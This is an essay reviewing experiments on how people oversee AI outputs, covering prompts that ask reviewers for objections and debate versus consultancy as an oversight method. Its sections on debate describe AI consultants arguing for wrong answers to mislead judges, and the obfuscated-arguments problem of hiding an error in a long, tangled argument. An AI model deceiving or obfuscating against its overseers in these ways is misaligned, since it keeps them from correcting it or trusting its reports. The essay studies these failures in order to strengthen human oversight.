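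People given AI help in these experiments often did worse than they would have by copying its answers. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people with AI solved 3.6 more problems than people without it, but ChatGPT alone did slightly better than the people using it. In the mammography experiment, radiologists who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 images. Weighting the accuracies that Dratsch and colleagues report by the numbers of right and wrong suggestions gives about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group did better than copying, and only slightly.

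People can also defer too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to answer this objection by choosing ones the AI nearly always got wrong. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore cannot explain why people stopped declining to answer. But the participants did not choose the questions and had little reason to expect such an unreliable model. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were frequently right on five of the six. A person used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers. The experiments show how much harm deference can do when an AI is unexpectedly bad, but they can't show that the participants were irrational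 to defer.

Even when it is reasonable to defer to an AI, overseers shouldn't be more confident than the AI is accurate. Someone who knows only that the AI is right 70% of the time should follow it and be 70% sure. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, participants were right on 65% of the problems, but their average confidence was about 80%. An overseer who defers on every output also cannot identify the ones that need correction.

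### Making answers harder to read

Making an answer harder to read may not correct any false confidence that ease produces. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick problems, including the bat-and-ball puzzle, when the text was in a hard-to-read font. They suggested that the difficulty, or disfluency, made people think more carefully. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved.

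This result is compatible with a link between ease and the feeling of rightness, because the pooled analysis concerned correct solutions, and people may feel less sure of an answer yet still fail to find a better one. A hard-to-read font is equally hard to read whether the text is right or wrong, so if it lowered confidence at all, it would probably cause general doubt. The bat-and-ball puzzle, by contrast, lowers confidence through something specific to the wrong answer.

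Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that poor readability can even make judges more likely to approve errors. After training, the model's faulty programs were harder to follow, with more complicated structure and fewer separate parts. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. But they approved more of the faulty ones, because they relied on tests that the programs passed instead of working out what the code did.

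Thinking harder may not be enough if the overseer lacks the knowledge to find the error. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic mistakes about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results.

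## Asking overseers for reasons the output may be wrong

An overseer who starts from a finished answer may never think of anything that conflicts with it. The most direct remedy is to have them write down how the answer could be wrong before they approve it. Psychologists first tried such exercises on people who were judging their own quiz answers or explaining past events, and designers of AI tools have since adopted them. The exercises need little more than a question and a text box, but they depend on what the overseer can think of, which is a serious limit when the model's answer draws on knowledge the overseer lacks.

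### Listing reasons against an answer

In the simplest version, the person writes down evidence against an answer before rating their confidence in it. Their confidence should fall if the list includes serious evidence. The exercise is based on the assumption that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that favours their preferred answer and give it too much weight. According to *Known Unknowns* (2015), much of the research on correcting overconfidence starts from this assumption.

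Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested the effect of asking people for reasons, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions without being asked for reasons and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they listed all the reasons they could find for and against each possible answer in a grid and rated the strength of each reason before choosing. In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer first, then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each.

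| What people wrote | People analysed | Right answers, without → with reasons | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One supporting reason | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One contradicting reason | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

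The full list removed most of the overconfidence. Confidence fell and accuracy rose, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant. Writing only a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing only a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, but it lowered average confidence by less than one point. Writing one reason of each kind had no significant effect. The contradicting reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting ones.

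The paper does not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so these averages can't show whether people also doubted their right answers. The Brier score's discrimination term, which the paper calls resolution, improved from 0.009 to 0.018 with the full list, but this change was not significant either.

A further analysis of the full lists suggests that much of the doubt did not depend on how strong the objections were. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it, so people who had just written a strong objection were about as confident as people who had written a weak one or none. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowers confidence in all answers, while people still use the supporting evidence to decide which answers to be more confident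 in.

Some people also had trouble producing objections. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. Overseers might find it easier to object to an AI's answer than to one they chose themselves, but these experiments did not test that, because everyone judged their own answers. The exercise does not always help professionals either. Lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated than lawyers who did not.

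### Considering the opposite

A person can also suppose that the opposite of a claim is true and ask how the evidence would then look. For example, an overseer who reads that a medical scan is clear might ask whether the same image would have seemed to support a report of a tumour just as well. The exercise should change how people weigh the evidence, and their confidence should change only as a result.

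*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports the founding experiments, which had 150 participants in all. One used evidence on social issues to study biased assimilation, the tendency to accept new evidence more readily when it agrees with one's views. The other studied how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for confirmation. The researchers led people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made opposite possibilities more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

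Telling reviewers to "review this carefully" resembles the appeal to fairness, because it tells them what attitude to take and leaves them to work out what to do. However, the experiments measured bias, not confidence in an answer, and had no set of right and wrong outputs, so they can't show whether the exercise makes people doubt right outputs.

The method can also reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a figure they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts to list arguments against such a figure, and the figure then influenced their estimates less. An AI's estimate of a price or a risk could also act as an anchor. Weakening its influence helps only if the AI's estimate is wrong, because moving away from an accurate estimate makes the overseer's judgment less accurate.

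### Explaining how the answer works

With an explanation prompt, the overseer writes out step by step how a conclusion follows or how something works. Doing this should make them notice gaps in their explanation and become less sure that they understand the subject.

The underlying effect is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated in 2002. People believe they can explain things in more depth than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms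 than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

An AI's explanation may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. An overseer who has just read a fluent account of a mechanism could therefore overestimate how well they understand it until they try to explain it themselves.

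The wording of the prompt probably matters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A reviewer asked the same question about a piece of code could likewise answer by describing what the code is for. "Write down what happens to the input at each step" is less ambiguous. "Why is this answer right?" would be a poor choice because it invites supporting reasons, which made no difference in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment.

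Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own understanding and did not judge whether any answer was right. A drop in that rating shows what the overseer doesn't understand, which may have little to do with what the AI got wrong. An overseer who can't follow a proof will fail to explain it whether it is correct or faulty. The prompt could still help an organisation decide which outputs need a more expert reviewer.

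### Imagining that the answer proved wrong

One way to ask for reasons is to have the overseer assume that the output has already been found wrong and explain how the error happened. Project teams use a similar exercise, the premortem, in which they imagine that a plan has failed and look for the cause. Overseers should find it easier to think of specific weak points when they assume an error than when they are asked whether anything might be wrong.

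The closest early evidence concerns hindsight bias, people's tendency to see an event as having been predictable once they know how it turned out. Koriat and colleagues report that Fischhoff found neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it. But Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) greatly reduced it by having people write briefly how they would have explained an outcome that did not occur.

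An AI's finished answer, like a reported outcome, can make the alternatives hard to see. But the answer may be false, whereas the outcomes in these experiments were facts. The experiments also measured how likely people thought an event had been, not their confidence in right and wrong answers.

### How many reasons to ask for

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking people for as many as ten objections can make them surer than they were before. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told most of them who had won, but named the British to some and the Gurkhas to others. The students then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

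In the second experiment, with 79 students, those who did not learn the outcome put the chance of winning at 48% for the side they were asked about. Students who learned the outcome and listed nothing said they would have given the winner a 58% chance, which is the usual hindsight bias. Asking students to list two thoughts lowered the figure to 54%, but asking for ten raised it to 68%. Similarly, in the first experiment, with 56 students, those asked for two thoughts gave the losing side a 45% chance, and those asked for ten gave it 24%.

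Sanna and colleagues attribute the backfire to how difficult the task felt. Students who struggled to think of ten ways seem to have concluded that there weren't many. In the second experiment, the harder students found the task, the more probable they thought the reported outcome had been, with a correlation of 0.78. Asking for two did not clearly help either, since 54% was not significantly different from 58%. The experiments are therefore better evidence against asking for ten reasons than for asking for two.

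The effect of asking for more reasons also depends on how people explain the difficulty of thinking of them. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants thought of either 4 or 12 other ways that a college football match, or the 2000 US presidential election, could have ended. Thinking of 12 again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Overseers working outside their field may do the same, so asking them for many reasons may not make them more overconfident. But they could also take their lack of knowledge as a reason to defer to the AI.

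People improved the most in Koriat and colleagues' longest exercise, in which they listed every reason they could find. This appears to contradict the result above, but they had no quota to fill. They wrote 3.17 reasons per question on average and could stop when they ran out, so few of them would have failed the way people do when asked for ten.

Difficulty can be real evidence when the request is small. Suppose that 75% of an AI's outputs are right. An overseer who looks for one serious objection finds one for 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. After finding an objection, the overseer should put the chance that the output is right at

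$$\frac{0.75\times0.2}{0.75\times0.2+0.25\times0.6}=0.50$$

and after finding none, at

$$\frac{0.75\times0.8}{0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.4}\approx0.86$$

If an overseer searches fairly for reasons the output may be wrong and finds none, their confidence should thus rise from 75% to 86%. Failing to find ten reasons doesn't justify such a rise if the overseer would fall short of ten whether the output was right or wrong.

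Requiring everyone to write exactly one objection has a related flaw. People will write something just to get past the screen, so the presence of an objection is not evidence of whether the output is right or wrong. Only the objection's strength can then help overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones, and Koriat and colleagues' participants took little account of strength. It seems better to ask for one or two reasons and accept "none found" as an answer.

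### Questioning an AI's plan

AI systems often present a plan of the steps they propose to take, along with a draft based on it. In an experiment with 214 people, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts for reviewing such plans.

In the Assumptions group, participants picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed about the project when it chose that step. Naming an assumption gives a reviewer something specific to check against the task. In the WhatIf group, participants picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed, which is similar to imagining that the answer proved wrong. Another group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

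All participants reviewed the same plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps), and the drafts contained the same errors. Participants rated how ready the output was, answered their prompt, rated the output again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted over-reliance when participants accepted a flawed output in their feedback, and under-reliance when they rejected a sound one.

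Over-reliance was lowest in the Assumptions group and highest in the WhatIf group. Only these two groups differed significantly in over-reliance, so neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. The paper concludes that the Assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but its main comparisons show only that this prompt did better than WhatIf.

The study found no sign that the prompts made people doubt sound outputs. The control group had the highest rate of under-reliance and the Assumptions group the lowest, though the differences were not significant. This was a weak test because only two of the five tasks had sound plans, and one of those was an easy warm-up. Participants also rated their confidence in the plan and the draft, but the reported results concern readiness and feedback, so they don't show whether confidence fell more for flawed outputs than for sound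 ones.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. Its accuracy estimates were 33% in the Assumptions group, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither prompt and 58% with WhatIf, the reverse of the unadjusted order. Yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. The adjusted analysis also reverses the difference between tasks, showing higher accuracy on those with planted errors, so its model may have predicted errors instead of correct judgments. If so, the Assumptions group did best in both analyses. But its difference from the control group was not significant in the adjusted pairwise comparison (p = 0.33).

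The two prompts also differed in how much help they gave. For the Assumptions prompt, GPT-4o had written specific assumptions for each step of each plan, and participants could choose from these or write their own, whereas the WhatIf questions came from a fixed template. The Assumptions prompt's advantage may therefore have come partly from the prewritten assumptions. If so, a blank box labelled "Name an assumption" might help less.

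Neither prompt measurably increased participants' reported overall effort. Participants found answering both prompts more mentally demanding than answering the Assumptions prompt alone. They also rated the combination the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Designers who rely on user ratings might therefore choose the wrong prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people think aloud while working through some of the tasks. After either prompt, participants often went back to the source documents, even when they had barely looked at them before. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. After the Assumptions prompt, this person went back to one step of the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that was not in the source. So the prompts may help mainly by getting people to compare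 the output with something else.

Other researchers have proposed Socratic questions, which lead people to examine their own reasoning. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, cites a 2025 taxonomy of such questions by Fischer and colleagues for AI-assisted clinical decisions. The taxonomy can help designers find questions to ask, but it is not evidence that the questions improve judgment. De Jong also reports an experiment on cognitive forcing in which people made the effort when they felt able to reason independently and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. If the same holds for Socratic questions, they will help least when overseers feel unable to judge the output themselves.

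### One contract summary, right and wrong

The following sequence is an illustration that combines several of these prompts. It is for someone who reviews an AI's summary of a contract.

1. Which sentence of the summary would do the most damage if it were wrong?
2. What must the contract say, or leave out, for that sentence to be true?
3. Imagine that the sentence has proved wrong. What is the most likely reason? Give one, or write "none found".
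4. Which passage of the contract would settle the matter? Find it and copy out the words.
5. How sure are you now, from 0% to 100%, that the sentence is right?

Suppose a manager wants to rent office equipment, and the AI's summary of the contract says that either party may end it with 30 days' notice. After a first reading, the manager is 85% sure that this is correct. This is the most important sentence in the summary because the firm may move within a year. It can be true only if the contract sets no minimum rental period, and if it is wrong, the most likely reason is that another part of the contract sets one.

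In the first case, the summary is right. The manager looks up the termination clause, which allows either party to leave "at any time" on 30 days' notice, and confirms that the section on duration sets no minimum term. The manager's confidence rises to 95%, and they approve the summary.

In the second case, the summary is wrong. The termination clause allows 30 days' notice only "after the Initial Term", and the section on duration sets that term at 24 months. The manager's confidence in the summary drops to 5%, and they reject it.

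The manager answers the first three questions the same way in both cases, because what the manager has read by then is the same. If the questions stopped there, the manager's confidence might fall from 85% to 70% in both cases, which would be general doubt. The answers differ only at the fourth question, when the manager reads the contract. A reason against an output is useful here mainly because it helps the overseer decide what to check.

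Asking for reasons can also direct an overseer's attention to the wrong problem. A manager who has never come across a minimum rental period might write that the notice may have to be in writing. The manager would then find that the contract does require written notice, treat the omission as minor, and approve the wrong summary with more confidence than before. An AI could suggest the objection that the manager missed, but the manager would then have to judge that objection too.

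## Showing arguments for both sides

An overseer who can't think of an objection may still recognise a good one. In a debate, a second AI or expert raises the objections. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, training AI systems to win debates should teach them to be truthful.

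### How a debate and a consultancy run

Michael and colleagues had people at New York University, most of them competitive debaters, argue about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. Each debate went through these steps:

1. The judge reads the question and says how probable each answer is, usually about 50%.
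2. Each debater gets one answer to defend and writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotations from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations in yellow.
3. The judge reads both statements, revises the probabilities, and can ask questions or say what would settle the matter.
4. The debaters reply one after the other, and the judge revises the probabilities again.
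5. The judge asks for another round, at the cost of a small penalty, or ends the debate. Everyone then learns the right answer.

In a consultancy, the judge goes through the same steps with a single expert, who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The expert can write and quote twice as much per round, so the judge gets the same amount of text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

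Suppose a consultant defends the contract summary that overlooked the minimum rental period. The consultant can quote only the words about 30 days' notice, and a manager who has never come across a minimum rental period would see no conflict. An opposing debater would quote the clause that sets the minimum, so the manager would have two passages to reconcile without having to spot the problem alone.

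An opponent also helps the judge interpret a lack of contrary evidence. When a consultant presents none, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to present such evidence, so a claim that goes unanswered is more likely to be true.

When judges see arguments for both sides, they see a case against right answers as well as wrong ones, so the existence of such a case isn't evidence that an answer is wrong. A judge who notices only that both sides have arguments will doubt right and wrong answers alike. The judge's doubt is calibrated only if the case against a wrong answer is usually stronger than the case against a right one, and the judge can tell.

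### How accurate and how sure judges were

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges in 413 sessions, some of which used GPT-4 in place of the human experts. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Judges were also better calibrated after debates, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 after consultancies. At confidence levels below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in both. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

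The study's scoring rule shows how much confident errors cost. If $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the score is

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Consultancy judges picked the right answer about three times in four but still scored worse on average than a judge who read nothing and said 50%. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this, but overconfidence alone can also push the average below −1. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always 95% sure scores $0.74\log_2 0.95+0.26\log_2 0.05\approx-1.18$ on average, while an equally accurate judge who is always 74% sure scores about −0.83.

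Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less from the story than people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because catching it in a lie was enough to decide the question. The researchers added consultancies and GPT-4 partway through the project, so the comparisons are not fully controlled.

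Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by selecting their arguments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds on questions of the same kind. In the test phase, 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript.

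These judges were underconfident after debates, unlike Michael and colleagues' judges at the top of the scale. This study's scale stopped at 95%, which left less room for overconfidence, and the researchers had kept only judges who agreed well with others and explained their answers well. The judges' confidence was useful for deciding which judgments to keep. Keeping only those made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

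In both experiments the judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of masks and vaccines. They judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

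Debate improved judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Only the debate judges ended up better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, and only slightly. Judges remained overconfident in both settings, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, debate still raised confidence by 9.9 points, compared with 20.0 for consultancy.

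The difference between the two settings may be partly due to who the judges were. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges started with about the same accuracy and Brier score as the consultancy judges, which suggests that they knew no more about the claims. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

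The most recent of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger debater than GPT-4o. In it, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

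The debate group's gain was statistically significant, but part of it may come from the group's low starting accuracy of 41%, since guessing on two-option questions would raise that to 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Reading it raised their accuracy by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant.

| Experiment | Who argued | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Confidence after debate and consultancy |
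|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | 84% | 74% | calibration error 0.11 and 0.17 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | calibration error 0.16 and 0.17 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | better Brier score after debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | Brier score 0.231 and 0.335 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | – |

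Debate seems to correct confident mistakes less often than hesitant ones. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges who started out wrong ended up right 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was low, 50.0% if it was moderate, and 33.3% if it was high. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among people who had been less sure, though the difference of about four points was not significant. If this pattern holds, debate is least effective for the most overconfident overseers.

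Judgments that people make with high confidence after a debate are still more likely to be right. In Carro and colleagues' pooled sample, 61.3% of judgments after debate were right. People rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for roughly one in four of these judgments, and 75% of those were right. If the ratings are read as probabilities, people were overconfident by at least 10 percentage points even on these judgments.

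Several judges together are more accurate than one. Khan and colleagues found that adding up judges' confidence in each answer raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 65.3%, from votes weighted by confidence. Discussing a debate in small groups did not help, as people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This is some evidence on the UK AI Security Institute's question of whether raters should discuss an output before they score it.

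### When the AI chooses its own answer

Debate can easily outperform a consultant who is wrong half the time, because a judge who always trusts that consultant scores only 50%. Real assistants choose their own answers and are usually right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore compared open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chose and another argues against it. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and several weaker models.

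In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, where the AI had an opponent, they were much better at spotting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. The AI chose correctly on 88% of the questions based on a text that the judge could not see, so debate would improve overall accuracy there only if judges gained more than seven percentage points on wrong answers for each point they lost on right ones. Judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on these questions. The AI was right on 84% of text questions without a hidden source and 71% of questions with images, and on both kinds the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and open consultancy.

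However, AI judges are imperfect substitutes for people. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges debates by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Most of these models already had far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges did, so a debate could improve their accuracy less and had more room to reduce it.

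### Two arguments and a chat

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested human judges in a setting close to ordinary use. They told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had asked the model all the questions in advance and arranged them so that its guess was right on exactly three of each person's questions.

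People first gave their own answer and the probability that it was correct. Half then read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone could chat freely with GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer and probability, and people spent about seven minutes per question. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplied the guesses, which is unfortunate because a model's answer in the chat did not always match its guess.

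| | Without the two arguments | With the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 69% | 73% |
| Average move towards the model's guess, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

On average, people were right 55% of the time before using the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Showing people the two arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the arguments did improve accuracy on questions where the model's guess was wrong, with no sign of a matching loss where it was right. Telling some people about a possible bonus made no significant difference.

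People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's guess, by 1.07 in log-odds instead of 1.60. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a person who starts at 50% ends at 74% after a move of 1.07 and at 83% after a move of 1.60. Overall, people moved further when the guess was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80), but the study found no evidence that the arguments widened this gap. By that measure, the arguments made people more doubtful of the model's guesses whether they were right or wrong.

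### Better at spotting errors, with a worse score

These seemingly contradictory results can all be true. The accuracy figures are the easiest to reconcile. Only a quarter of the questions had a wrong guess, so a gain of 16 percentage points on those questions would raise overall accuracy by 4 points. The groups differed by that amount, which is too small for this study to distinguish from chance.

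The Brier score also depends on people's confidence. Imagine two groups who each judge 100 answers from a model that is right on 75.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right answers | 75 of 75 | 65 of 75 |
| Accept wrong answers | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Right judgments in total | 75 | 75 |
| Confidence in each judgment | 80% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.21 |

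The second group catches 10 of the 25 errors, while the first catches none. It also rejects 10 right answers, so the two groups make the same number of right judgments. On average, the second group's members move less towards the model's answer because they are less sure and sometimes disagree with the model. Their Brier score is worse, at 0.21, because they are only 60% sure of their judgments but are right 75% of the time. They would get the same score if they were 90% sure of each judgment, because they would then be overconfident.

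Recchia and colleagues give an explanation similar to the first version, that people who saw no arguments trusted the model more, mostly deferred to it, and were usually right to. That can't be the whole explanation. If everyone had started at 50% and moved by their group's average, the group with arguments would have scored slightly better, since 74% is close to the model's real accuracy. The arguments must also have changed which answers people doubted, or how much their confidence varied, in ways that did not match closely enough which answers were right. With a model that was wrong half the time, the second imaginary group would score 0.23 and the first 0.34, so the researchers are right to warn that the difference may not recur elsewhere.

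Recchia and colleagues' published Brier scores are not comparable with those from Rahman and colleagues' experiment. On the scale Rahman and colleagues used, someone who is right 73% of the time and always 100% sure would score only 0.27. Recchia and colleagues probably added the errors for both answers, which doubles the score.

People who resisted a wrong guess usually did so with help from the chat. In 40 of 72 such cases, they got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned from different questions, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer in the chat. A more consistent model would give overseers fewer contradictions to find, whether or not it was right.

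The experiment gave people one argument per side, and neither side could reply to the other. In *Confirmation Bias*, a later and shorter version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) call the experiment preliminary and note that they did not test debates with several turns.

### An AI devil's advocate

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to keep the AI's answer and add a second AI that only argues against it. This devil's advocate should make the overseer feel conflicted even when they otherwise wouldn't, but it objects to right answers as readily as to wrong ones.

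Ma and colleagues tested something similar with news items and found that arguing against people's first choices reduced over-reliance on the less accurate AI. But that AI challenged the participant's opinion, whereas an overseer's devil's advocate would challenge another AI's output.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancies contain a larger test of the same kind, although the researchers did not design them as one. The consultant's side was assigned at random, so in 223 sessions the consultant argued against the judge's first opinion.

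| Judge's first answer | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the consultant argued for the right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |

The objections changed the minds of three-quarters of the judges who were wrong and half of those who were right. But because more judges had started out right, the objections corrected 62 answers and made 71 right answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

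The same rates would sharply reduce accuracy if the starting point were more accurate. If 90% of the outputs an overseer approves are right, and a devil's advocate reverses 75% of the wrong approvals and 51% of the right ones, accuracy falls to about 52%. Real overseers might defend an AI's answer more firmly than their own hunch, and a devil's advocate might find less to say against right answers when the evidence is clear. Still, the figures show that a single persuasive critic can easily cause more errors than it corrects.

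Letting someone answer the critic appears to help judges keep right answers. At every level of initial confidence, judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates abandoned right answers less often than judges in consultancies. Among those with low confidence, the rate was 11.8% in debates and 40.7% in consultancies, while judges corrected wrong answers about as often in both settings. A designer who adds a devil's advocate should therefore probably let the original AI respond to it, which makes the arrangement an open debate.

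### Arguments too tangled to check

This approach assumes that the honest side can show the judge where the other side is wrong. A skilled debater could prevent that by hiding an error in an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, after a 2020 post by Beth Barnes on the AI Alignment Forum.

Suppose a debater gives a false proof in 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each step looks 99% certain. The opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step fails. Picking a step at random would expose the error one time in a hundred. A judge who finds every step convincing may feel sure of the conclusion. But if the steps are independent and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only

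$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37$$

A judge who reasoned this way would avoid false confidence in the bad proof but would also distrust sound proofs of the same length. To be calibrated, the judge needs some way to tell bad proofs from sound ones.

Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry about questions whose best arguments are too complex for the judge. They hope judges would report uncertainty on such questions instead of confidently choosing the wrong side. But this requires judges to be well calibrated at high confidence, and their judges were not.

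Confusing arguments have caused few of the errors observed so far. Michael and colleagues classed only 4% of the debates that judges got wrong as confusing, and Khan and colleagues classed 9%. Far more often, the debater defending the correct answer failed to use good evidence. This happened in 46% of the wrong judgments in the first study and 67% in the second. In a third of the wrong judgments in the first study, the judge stopped after one round or just after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Requiring one more round in those cases would be an easy fix.

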